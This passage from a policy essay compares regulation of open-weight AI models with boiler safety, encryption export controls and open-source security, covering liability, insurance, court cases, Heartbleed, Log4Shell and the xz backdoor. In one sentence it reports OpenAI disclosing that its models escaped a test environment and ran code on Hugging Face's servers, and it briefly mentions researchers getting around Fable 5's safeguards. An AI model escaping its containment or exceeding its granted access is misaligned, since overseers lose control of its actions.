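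*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that slow effects at first do not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The objection seems right, but it weakens the case for resilience less than it appears to, because that case does not depend on slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor say so themselves in a second essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), where they write that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. They also accept that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, but they draw the opposite conclusion from their critics, which is that governments should put their effort into defence if restrictions gain only a few months.

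They are less opposed to testing than this may suggest. They consider voluntary evaluations before release a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare, and they think restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They object mainly to licences and bans, because these would burden companies that have harmed nobody and would probably grow stricter as models improved.

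### Where the harm falls

Boiler explosions mostly hurt people nearby, and ASME describes their consequences as "locally focused". Some boilers travelled farther. Fitch mentions some that flew half a mile, and in St. Louis in 2017 one the size of a van landed in another company's offices. The victims were workers, passengers and neighbours, and the owner usually lost property as well. A state could protect its own people by tightening its factory rules, but steamboats crossed state lines, which is why Alabama's law achieved so little.

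Many AI accidents are local in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed two-thirds of cases. The patients were in the hospitals that had chosen to use it, and a health regulator could require better testing. Narayanan and Kapoor write that accidents from unsafe adoption would cause harm "primarily locally", but they explicitly exclude cyberattacks on other countries from that claim. Someone with downloaded weights can attack a hospital on another continent, and the rules of the attacker's country do not protect the patients if its government does not enforce them.

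### Whether officials can find the operator

A boiler is large and hard to move, so an inspector can find it, post a certificate and return the next year. Banks that use AI are just as easy to find. For now, so are most users of the largest open models, because they rely on hosting companies.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on AI, argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to detect and stop abuse. This is a good reason to place duties on hosts, but it does not apply to models people run at home.

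Even when investigators know what happened, they may not know what caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media. When a self-driving car crashes, people can usually tell whose product failed, and Cruise, a self-driving company, fell behind its rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds have done. The role of AI in a crime could be similarly hard to establish if the attacker leaves no sign of which model helped, or whether one did.

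Chilson and Whitehair's plan depends on catching the person responsible, but resilience works even if nobody is caught. For example, a company that sells synthetic DNA can screen every order for dangerous sequences without knowing who used an AI model. However, potential victims or taxpayers have to pay for protection against someone else's product. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended, and admit that the American government has done little so far.

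### Whether accidents teach in time

Congress passed an effective law in 1852 in response to explosions that had been front-page news for decades. One of them, on the *Aetna* in New York harbour, killed 13 people in 1824. ASME did not publish its code until the Hartford company was nearly 50 years old. People learned from each explosion because no one could hide it and it left a wreck to examine. They could also apply the lesson to boilers already in service, and by 1920 the Hartford company's inspectors had condemned almost 30,000 of them.

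Financial regulators have learned faster. After the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, they introduced new curbs, including automatic trading halts. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as a model for AI. The crash was sudden and costly, but the trading firms and exchanges survived it, and regulators could give them orders.

AI incidents are easier to miss. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and run code on Hugging Face's servers. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the European duty to report such events has important limits. It also cites two incidents from May and June 2026 that came to light later, one of them a breach of an Australian government health portal, as further evidence that companies may report too little.

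Those incidents involved a closed-model company that knew what its systems had done, whereas the developer of an open-weight model may never hear of an accident. Learning from accidents is still reasonable where each one is small, as with a bad medical tool or a faulty loan decision. Boilers became safe only after thousands of deaths, mostly in disasters that killed fewer than 200 people each. A single engineered epidemic could kill far more than that before anyone learned from it.

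### Liability and insurance

Another reply is that lawsuits and insurance could make new rules on models unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor, following the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, prefer liability to restrictions imposed in advance, but acknowledge that the cause of a harm is often uncertain and that fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products.

The 1838 Act made it easier to sue steamboat owners, but hardly anyone did, because the owners could not pay. Suppose a company with $10 million in assets releases a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the company can never lose more than its assets. Its expected cost is therefore only $100,000, a hundredth of the expected harm, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it much too little reason to be careful.

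Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, and an insurer might inspect models as the Hartford company inspected boilers. The insurer would need to know how often losses occur and how large they can get. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that companies can price car insurance from records of past accidents, but no such record exists for catastrophic AI risk. Boiler insurers had the same difficulty with their rarest losses. Fitch compared predicting catastrophic explosions to predicting earthquakes and concluded that the wisest course was the best possible inspection.

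In 2026 many insurers have instead been withdrawing cover for the risk. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has introduced exclusions for claims arising from the output of generative AI, HSB reports. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market with no clear standard, in which policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputes over claims. In October the head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). By November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most of the businesses affected had not checked their cover (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for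 AI*). Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk data to insurers, said that insurers were removing cover for AI faster than they were adding it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

HSB, the old Hartford boiler company and now part of the German reinsurer Munich Re, has moved in the other direction. In March it launched liability insurance for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI (Musselwhite, 2026, *Munich Re’s HSB launches AI Liability Insurance for small businesses*). The policy covers lawsuits over injuries, property damage and advertising, including claims of libel or copyright infringement. HSB sells it only through other insurers, and in April it was still waiting for regulators' approval.

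Insurance could encourage a shop or law firm to use AI more carefully, roughly as boiler insurance encouraged factory owners to take more care with their boilers. It would not affect criminals, who will not buy it, and it would put no pressure on the developer who published the weights. A legislature could make developers liable for foreseeable misuse and require them to insure against it. Insurers would then want to see test results before covering a release, so in practice the rule would apply to the model before anyone had used it.

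## Restrictions on copying: the case of encryption

A rule that applies before anyone has used a model has to control who can obtain the weights. People who think such control is futile usually cite encryption. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption software until January 2000, when it lifted most of the restrictions.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message with a number called a key, so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, almost no one except governments and armies had strong encryption methods. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that gives each person a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message to them, and a linked private key, with which only they can decrypt it. This let strangers write to each other securely without first meeting to agree on a key. The next year, three mathematicians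 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology turned the idea into a working system called RSA.

The US government classed encryption products as munitions, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history written for a group that campaigns for strong encryption, reports that officials refused most applications to export products with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tried a million keys a second would get through them all in 13 days, but would need about 2,300 years for a 56-bit key.

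Companies could sell strong encryption inside the United States, but making a separate, weaker version for export was expensive. Jarvis and Martin report in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that manufacturers often made only the weak version and sold it everywhere. The export rules also covered people who sold nothing, because officials counted posting encryption software on the Internet as an export.

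### PGP and the Clipper chip

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. People uploaded it only to American sites, but it soon spread around the world. The US Customs Service began investigating its export in 1993. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason, and by then nobody could have recalled the copies.

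The White House tried a different approach in April 1993, when it proposed that manufacturers put a government-designed microchip, the Clipper chip, into telephones. The chip encrypted calls strongly, but two federal agencies would each hold half of its key and release the halves to police who had legal authority for a wiretap. Officials called this key escrow. Using the chip was voluntary, though the government planned to buy so many Clipper phones that the market would follow. Two of the 320 public comments on the plan were favourable.

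In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the part of the system that let police decrypt calls. With each call, the chip sent a block of data from which officials could recover the key. The receiving chip would not work unless this block passed a check, but the check was only 16 bits long, so a user could submit made-up blocks until one passed. This would take 2¹⁶, or 65,536, attempts on average, and would give the user strong encryption that the government could not unlock.

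Officials gave up the chip but kept pursuing access to encryption keys, which private companies would hold under later versions of the plan. From late 1996, the government let exporters sell 56-bit encryption abroad for two years if they promised to build products with recoverable keys. The plan needed other countries to accept it, but in 1997 the European Commission rejected it and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development declined to endorse it.

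In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published a study that Congress had ordered. The council concluded that widespread use of encryption was inevitable in the long run and that the advantages outweighed the disadvantages. It opposed any law against making, selling or using encryption within the United States, but recommended that the government relax export controls progressively without eliminating them.

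The government did roughly that. In November 1996 President Bill Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's ordinary export rules. In September 1998 the administration allowed 56-bit exports without requiring any promise about keys. A year later it announced that it would drop nearly all limits on retail products. The new rules, issued in January 2000, also freed publicly available source code, which ended the legal uncertainty around programs like PGP. Some limits remained, mainly on sales to foreign governments and to countries under sanctions.

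### The court cases

Three Americans challenged the export rules as a violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Phil Karn, an engineer, had asked to export a textbook on cryptography and a disk containing the source code printed in it. The State Department allowed the book but not the disk. A judge dismissed his case in 1996.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a short program that turned a kind of function he could legally export into an encryption method. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code is speech and that the export licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking). The rules set no deadline for a licensing decision and did not let a court review it. An appeals court agreed in May 1999 but withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case.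 The government changed the rules before the rehearing took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor, sued because he thought he might need a licence to teach his own encryption program to a class that included foreign students. A district court ruled against him in 1998. In April 2000 an appeals court reversed that ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code, but the government had lifted most of the controls three months earlier.

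### Why the government gave way

Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people who took part in the dispute over key escrow, including former officials, a software lobbyist and privacy campaigners. They concluded that industry pressure was the main reason the policy ended. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the Clinton administration's committee on encryption, told them that industry was "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". The policy papers his committee sent to the President never mentioned the court cases as relevant, and he described PGP as "background noise" because so few people used it. A technical director at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, thought instead that the rulings and public anger about privacy had been decisive.

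People gave these accounts from memory about 25 years later, and only a fifth of those approached agreed to talk. But several officials with no reason to flatter software companies gave the same account as the companies' allies.

The companies' argument depended on encryption being available from foreign suppliers. In 1993 their trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. By June 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing such products in nearly 70 countries, and judged the products comparable in quality to American ones on average. A 1998 study projected that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel in the early 1990s, recalled that nobody looked closely at the claim that key escrow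 would ruin foreign sales, because "nobody relies on [the] NSA for market studies".

Commercial pressure and foreign supply are hard to separate, since companies lose sales only when customers can buy elsewhere. The courts may have mattered more to the end of export controls than to the end of key escrow. Jarvis and Martin's account of the cases stops around 1997, when the administration abandoned escrow and the lawsuits were unfinished. Two years later, the appeals court ruled for Bernstein, four months before the White House announced that it would lift the controls. By then 258 members of the House of Representatives, a majority, had sponsored a bill to relax them. Commercial pressure was probably the main reason the controls ended, but they were also losing support in the courts and Congress.

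### What the controls delayed

The controls were partly effective. Bernstein writes on his cr.yp.to blog that in the late 1990s, 95 per cent of connections using SSL, the system that protected traffic between browsers and websites, were limited to 512-bit RSA, which was weak by then. (RSA keys have to be much longer than the keys described above, because an attacker can factor one large number instead of trying every key.) Strong encryption was available to people who sought it out, since RSA had been public for about twenty years and anyone could download PGP, but most people were still using the weak kind.

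This was close to what the NSA wanted. Baker told Jarvis and Martin that the agency would gladly have accepted a guarantee that no company making more than $10 million a year would ever write an encryption program. It expected small companies and amateurs to make mistakes that it could exploit. An agency that collects communications in bulk loses little when a few thousand careful people use PGP, but it would lose a great deal if every browser had strong encryption.

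Nobody outside the government can say how much intelligence it gained from the delay. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI and defended the Clipper chip, recalls that the bureau was not having much trouble with encryption at the time. That was either because the controls were working or because the problem was smaller than officials claimed.

The economic cost of the controls is also uncertain. Kehl and colleagues credit their end with helping to launch the Internet economy. Bernstein, who fought the controls in court, doubts that online commerce had to wait for strong encryption. Amazon's revenue rose from about $16 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, while most of its industry still relied on weak 512-bit keys.

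### FREAK and Logjam

The controls caused harm after they ended. Many companies left the old export-grade options in their software, where hardly anyone noticed them. In March 2015 researchers revealed an attack called FREAK, which the CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015) describes as forcing a connection down to weak encryption. It worked in four steps:

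1. A browser asks a website for a strong connection, and an attacker on the network between them changes the request to one for export-grade encryption.
2. The website still supports the old option and sends a 512-bit key.
3. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key although it never asked for one.
4. The attacker factors the key and can then read the traffic, including passwords.

Feisty Duck, a publisher of books on web security, put the cost of breaking such a key in 2015 at as little as $100 and a few hours of computing. Some servers kept the same weak key for a long time, so one calculation could expose many visitors. Censys, which scans the Internet for security problems, measured how many servers still offered the weak option on 3 March 2015 and how many did after operators had begun to fix them:

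| Servers for encrypted websites | 3 March 2015 | Later scan |
|---|---|---|
| With certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| All | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| At the million most popular domain names | 9.6% | 8.5% |

LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reported that the NSA's website was among those affected. Two months later, researchers announced Logjam, a similar attack on 512-bit keys for the method Diffie and Hellman had invented. Threatpost (2016) judged that only advanced attackers were likely to have the computing power to carry it out.

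These percentages measure exposure, not thefts, and the attack worked only on visitors whose browsers had the bug. But the bug was in how browsers handled export-grade keys, which existed only because of the export rules. The rules were meant to keep foreigners' communications easy to read, and because of them more than a third of trusted web servers still offered breakable encryption 15 years after the government had dropped the rules.

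### From encryption to open weights

As an argument about AI, the history of encryption usually runs like this:

1. The US government tried to stop strong encryption from spreading, and it failed.
2. It failed because anyone can copy software at almost no cost.
3. Anyone can copy published weights at almost no cost.
4. Restrictions on publishing weights would therefore fail too, and society would lose the benefits of open models for nothing.

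The first premise is only partly true. The controls kept strong encryption out of most products for years but did not keep it from determined people. A government that slowed the spread of a dangerous AI model among ordinary businesses but not among criminals would gain very little protection against misuse, because one capable attacker may be enough to cause a disaster.

The second premise leaves out the other ways encryption spread. PGP reached the rest of the world through copying, but a good programmer could also write strong encryption from published mathematics, as Zimmermann did, or type it in from a textbook like the one Karn sent abroad. To stop this, officials would have had to suppress a branch of mathematics that universities were teaching in many countries. Training a leading AI model, by contrast, takes a great deal of specialised computing power, so few organisations can be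 the first to publish one, and a government can find those in its own territory. However, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that American controls on chips have limited Chinese companies' computing but did not stop DeepSeek from releasing competitive open-weight models.

The third premise is true of the file but matters less if the file is hard to use. PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer in 1991, but most users of K3 depend on a hosting company, which a government can regulate. Governments will lose some of this advantage as smaller models improve.

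The conclusion also assumes that the two technologies have similar benefits and harms. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. Criminals use it to hide their activities, and ransomware gangs use it to lock victims' files, but it cannot find a way into a hospital's network or help design a virus. When more people encrypt their messages, almost everyone is safer. An open-weight model can help its user defend a network or attack someone else's, so wider use doesn't necessarily make other people safer.

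FREAK is more like removing some of a model's knowledge than like withholding the model. Withholding a model denies defenders a tool, but it does not weaken the software they already have. A model with less hacking knowledge might also overlook flaws in the code it writes, and that code could stay in use for decades. This is a guess, but developers who filter hacking knowledge out of their models could test it.

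The closest parallel between encryption and open-weight models is foreign supply. If the US government stopped American companies from publishing weights, their customers could download Chinese models instead. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under Clinton, told Jarvis and Martin that if people were going to buy encryption anyway, it was better for them to buy an American product than an Israeli, Russian or French one "that we didn't know anything about". Supporters of American open models make the same argument about Chinese models today.

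Encryption came from hundreds of companies in dozens of countries, while the strongest open-weight models come from a handful of companies, most of them in China. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments could therefore cover most of these models. No such agreement exists, and a restriction that applied only to American developers would put them at a disadvantage to foreign competitors, as American export controls on encryption did in the 1990s.

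### Export controls on model weights

The US government has twice applied export controls to AI models, and neither measure restricted open weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted weights that the developer had published, so a company would have needed a licence to send its unpublished weights to a data centre abroad but not to publish them online. The encryption rules, by contrast, treated posting software online as an export.

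In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

The second measure was much more abrupt. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its closed models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

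Anthropic later said in a statement, summarised in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), that the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In its earlier *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had replied that the technique uncovered only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Fable 5 returned gradually, and Mythos 5 was at first available only to American organisations.

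Just Security calls the order's breadth unprecedented. The department has often sent companies private letters requiring a licence for particular customers, mostly for chip equipment going to China, but this order covered all foreigners. Lawyers also dispute whether using a model on an American company's servers is an export.

The episode is poor evidence about open weights because Anthropic controlled its models, so it could withdraw two of them within hours and restore them 18 days later. If Commerce had sent the same letter to an American developer of open-weight models after publication, the company could have done little more than take down its own download page. Khawam concludes that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models only at the right chokepoints. The last chokepoint for the weights themselves is just before publication.

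An essay in Just Security argues that requiring an export licence for open-weight models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, which would destroy open access. It adds that export controls do little to prevent domestic misuse. Encryption controls had the same gap, since an American criminal could always buy strong encryption. Requiring every developer to pass a test before publishing, whoever the users were, would avoid both problems, though it would not be an export control.

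### Proposals to bar Chinese models

Unlike the encryption controls, which were meant to keep an American product from foreigners, proposals to ban Chinese open-weight models would keep a foreign product out of the United States. Tech Policy Press reports that some Trump administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. Export law governs what leaves a country, so it is poorly suited to blocking a file that comes in. Officials would have to rely on other powers, such as regulating the American companies that host or buy the models.

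These restrictions could work against businesses, which have lawyers and auditors. They would not stop an individual from downloading a copy from a server abroad, just as American law could not undo the spread of PGP overseas. A ban would therefore reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese suppliers, which is the House chairmen's concern, but it would do little to stop attackers.

Critics also think the proposals target the wrong conduct. Truth on the Market points out that, by the government's own account, the Chinese companies obtained access to American models by fraud and used smuggled chips. A company could do both without releasing its weights. Masnick (2026) compares the case for a ban to politicians' case against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and calls it a mixture of national security claims and fear of China. Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be a terrible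 idea, but denies that open models should therefore be exempt from rules on risk. It argues that developers of both open and closed models should reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

Restricting American open models might also strengthen Chinese ones. Another essay in Just Security accepts that export controls still cause real difficulties in fields such as chipmaking equipment. But it argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open releases and fine-tuning have spread innovation to every continent.

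### Whether weights are speech

An American law against publishing weights would also have to survive in court. The rulings for Bernstein and Junger concerned source code, which programmers write and read to exchange ideas. In 1994 John Gilmore of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, described a continuum from a book about cryptography, through source code and compiled programs, to a machine that only encodes. He said nobody knew where the right to publish ended along it. Weights seem to lie near compiled programs, because a computer can run them but people cannot read them.

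Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights function mainly as instructions for a machine, whereas people use source code to express ideas to each other. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They still classify a restriction on open release as a prior restraint, so they do not expect a government to win easily.

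An essay in Lawfare defends the opposite view, that a language model is made from human expression and is itself a form of "pure speech". On that view, courts would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason for a law and to draft it narrowly. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, accepting that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional but not that safety laws in general are. It notes that nobody at the company may hold the opinion a chatbot gives about the best Beatle, so that opinion is hard to treat as a message from one person to another.

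Rozenshtein's distinction seems most persuasive for a file that nobody can read. It is weaker when researchers publish weights so that others can study how a model works, which is closer to what Junger wanted to do in his classroom. The question may reach the courts soon. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the blogger thezvi quotes Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, as calling in June for lawsuits to establish that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression. Ball thought the lawsuits would need a better argument than "code is speech".

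Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but advises legislators to build First Amendment protections into any licensing system. Judge Patel's objections to the encryption rules suggest two such protections, a deadline for the decision and a right to challenge it in court. Developers would benefit from both even if judges decided that weights are not speech. Without them, an agency could block a release by never deciding, and a company could not contest a letter like the one Anthropic received, which gave no details of the danger.

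## Open-source software and the repair of flaws

Programmers had been sharing other kinds of source code for decades when the US government stopped controlling published encryption code in 2000. Advocates of open weights cite open-source software more often than any other precedent. They argue that sharing code created great economic value and made software more secure. The security claim matters more for governance, because if it also holds for model weights, publishing them would itself reduce the danger.

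### Free code and its value

The free software movement of the 1980s held that users should be free to run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve software. "Free" referred to these permissions, not the price. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, later defined what an open-source licence must allow.

In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) compared Meta's Llama 3.2 with that definition. Meta's licence required very large companies to get its permission and prohibited some uses, and the definition allows neither restriction. Meta could fix both problems by rewording the licence. It would be harder to meet the definition's requirement for source code in the form programmers prefer for making changes. Nobel and colleagues argue that a model's source code would have to include its training data, which Meta withheld.

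The best-known estimate of the value of open-source software comes from a 2024 working paper by the economists Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou. *The $9 Trillion Value Of Open Source* explains that they combined a census of the open-source code in companies' products with data on about 9 million company websites. They counted the lines of code in each package, then used a standard model of programming effort and wage data to estimate the cost of rewriting it.

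If package *j* would cost *c*ⱼ to rewrite and *n*ⱼ companies use it, the two values they calculated are roughly

supply-side value = Σ *c*ⱼ  and  demand-side value = Σ *c*ⱼ*n*ⱼ.

The supply-side value, the cost of rewriting every package once, came to about $4.15 billion. The demand-side value, the cost if every company had to write its own copy of each package it uses, came to $8.8 trillion. A package that would cost $100,000 to write and that 2,000 companies use adds $100,000 to the first total and $200 million to the second.

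The second total is very uncertain. *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024) gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. Heise online's *Harvard study* attributes more than $5 trillion of the total to packages in one programming language, Go.

In its reply to NTIA's inquiry, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) repeated the economists' finding that companies would have to spend 3.5 times more on software if open source did not exist. *Questioning the value of open source software* (openpath.quest) traces this figure to a comparison of the $8.8 trillion with the $3.4 trillion that companies spend on other software. But without free code, most companies would buy software from a few sellers or share the cost of writing it instead of each writing everything themselves, so the true saving is probably much smaller.

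The same caution applies to open-weight models. A company that could not download Kimi K3 would pay for a closed model or use a weaker one rather than train its own equivalent. The value of the open weights to that company is therefore the saving in price plus any control it gains.

### From many readers to a working fix

Programmers often explain the security of open-source software with the saying that "many eyes make all bugs shallow". For openness to protect users in this way, three things have to happen:

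1. Someone who reads or tests the public code finds a flaw and reports it.
2. A maintainer, meaning a person with authority over the project's official code, publishes a fix.
3. Users install the fix.

The July 2026 letter on open weights, which Microsoft hosts, says that open-source software showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and that AI safety may likewise depend on letting more people test and strengthen models. Three serious security failures show how well this has worked for software.

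#### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an open-source library that many websites use to encrypt connections. One of its features let a computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short message to repeat. The sender also stated the message's length, but OpenSSL did not verify that it was correct. An attacker could send almost nothing, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive that much nearby data from the server's memory, which might include passwords or private encryption keys.

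This flaw, known as Heartbleed, was simple, and anyone could read the code that caused it. It still went unreported for two years after OpenSSL released that code in March 2012. Neel Mehta, a Google employee, found it on 21 March 2014, and the security firm Codenomicon found it independently 12 days later. OpenSSL's developers released a fix on 7 April, only six days after Google told them.

Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, measured how quickly website operators responded. They estimated that 24 to 55 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular initially had the flaw. Two days after the announcement 11 per cent still had it, and almost two months later 3 per cent did. All but five of the 100 most popular sites were safe within a day. Attacks also began within a day, and eventually came from almost 700 sources. The researchers found no sign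 of attacks before the announcement.

After installing the fix, sites also had to replace their private keys and security certificates, because an attacker might already have copied the keys. Of the sites that still had the flaw after two days, only 10 per cent replaced their certificates in the next month, and 14 per cent of those kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. When the researchers wrote to the slowest operators, patching rose by 47 per cent compared with operators they had not yet contacted.

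#### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record events. In July 2013 a member of the public proposed a feature that let Log4j fetch data from other computers, and the volunteer maintainers reviewed and accepted it. With this feature, an attacker who could get the right text into a program's log could make the program download and run the attacker's code.

According to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body, the flaw in Log4j went unreported for more than eight years, until an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported it in November 2021. Developers often keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, but the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j, judged this impractical because the software was so widespread. The maintainers worked on the fix in public, and on 9 December, before they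 had released it, a Chinese security company posted about the flaw online. The board thought the company might have worked out the flaw from the draft fix but could not confirm this. The maintainers released the fix the next day, and within days one network company counted 400 attempted attacks a second.

Users then had to find out whether they had Log4j, because programmers had built it into thousands of other packages and nobody had a list of them. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on its response. *Mining for Lags in Updating Critical Security Threats* (2025) found that 73 per cent of the packages it studied had moved to a safe version within three months and 95 per cent within a year.

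Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) reports that about 13 per cent of the nearly 300 million Log4j downloads in 2025 were still of vulnerable versions, ranging from 8 per cent in France to 29 per cent in India. Sonatype sells tools for managing such components, and not every download ends up in a program in use. But the board had also expected vulnerable copies to remain in systems for a decade or longer. It was surprised that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted, though it noted that nobody collects reliable figures on exploitation.

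#### The xz backdoor

The first two flaws were accidents, but in 2024 someone deliberately added a backdoor (a hidden way in) to xz, a set of compression tools that most versions of the Linux operating system include. Lasse Collin had maintained xz alone and unpaid for years. In 2022 he received messages from several accounts, probably fake, complaining that he was too slow and urging him to share control. A helpful contributor who used the name Jia Tan became a second maintainer and later published the releases that contained the backdoor.

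Andres Freund, a software engineer, noticed that logging in to some test machines used too much processing power, and traced the cause to malicious code in xz. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that part of this code was only in the packages prepared for release, so someone who read only the project's public code would have missed it. He found the backdoor after about five weeks, before it reached the stable versions of the main Linux systems.

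Openness helped both Freund and the attacker. Freund could investigate the slow logins because he had the code, whereas the user of a closed product might have had to accept them, but his discovery also depended a lot on luck. The attacker got in because a stranger can earn a role in an open project.

In all three cases, maintainers fixed flaws within days or weeks of learning about them. Finding the flaws and getting every user to install the fix went less well. The cases show that public code can go unread for years, but they do not show that closed software is safer, since outsiders know much less about how long its flaws last.

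### Who does the repairs

Heartbleed drew attention to how few people maintained OpenSSL. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) reports that OpenSSL had no full-time developers and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although more than a billion phones and tablets shipped with its code in 2014 alone. Almost 1,500 reported problems were unanswered.

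The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, then persuaded technology companies to pool money in the Core Infrastructure Initiative. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a code audit, and donations paid for two more developers. By the end of 2016 the number of changes per month had tripled and the code had become less complex. Developers also found and fixed 91 flaws. Walden had no comparison with a similar project that received no new funding, but such a sharp change in a nearly inactive project is hard to explain by anything other than the funding.

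He warns against treating a rising count of reported flaws as a sign that software is becoming less safe. People reported 66 flaws in OpenSSL in the 16 years before Heartbleed and 110 in the five years after it. The count rose because people had finally started looking for flaws, which was also making the project safer.

Underfunding like OpenSSL's was common. Resilient Cyber's *Vulnpocalypse* cites a survey in which 60 per cent of open-source maintainers were unpaid, and 61 per cent of the unpaid maintainers worked alone. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou found that about 5 per cent of the programmers in their data had produced 96 per cent of the demand-side value. Companies get most of the benefit of this work, but each has little reason to pay for it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described the same problem for general-purpose technologies.

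In 2020 the Linux Foundation and several large companies set up the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which took over the earlier initiative's work. It publishes guidance and tools, and its Alpha-Omega project funds important open-source projects.

The European Union also used law. Its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 makes manufacturers responsible for the security of the digital products they sell, including the open-source components inside them. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in such a component must report it to the maintainers and share any fix it writes. The Act also created the category of open-source software steward, for organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a written security policy and cooperate with regulators, but regulators cannot fine it. Volunteers who write code without selling it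 have no such duties.

Most of this is still untested. From 11 September 2026, the Act required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers were exploiting. Most other duties, including the stewards' security policies, apply from 11 December 2027.

### AI discovery of flaws in 2026

Until 2026, finding flaws was slow, skilled work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company used its Claude Mythos Preview model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

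Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source code. A post on the Openwall (2026) security mailing list recorded the figures for May:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
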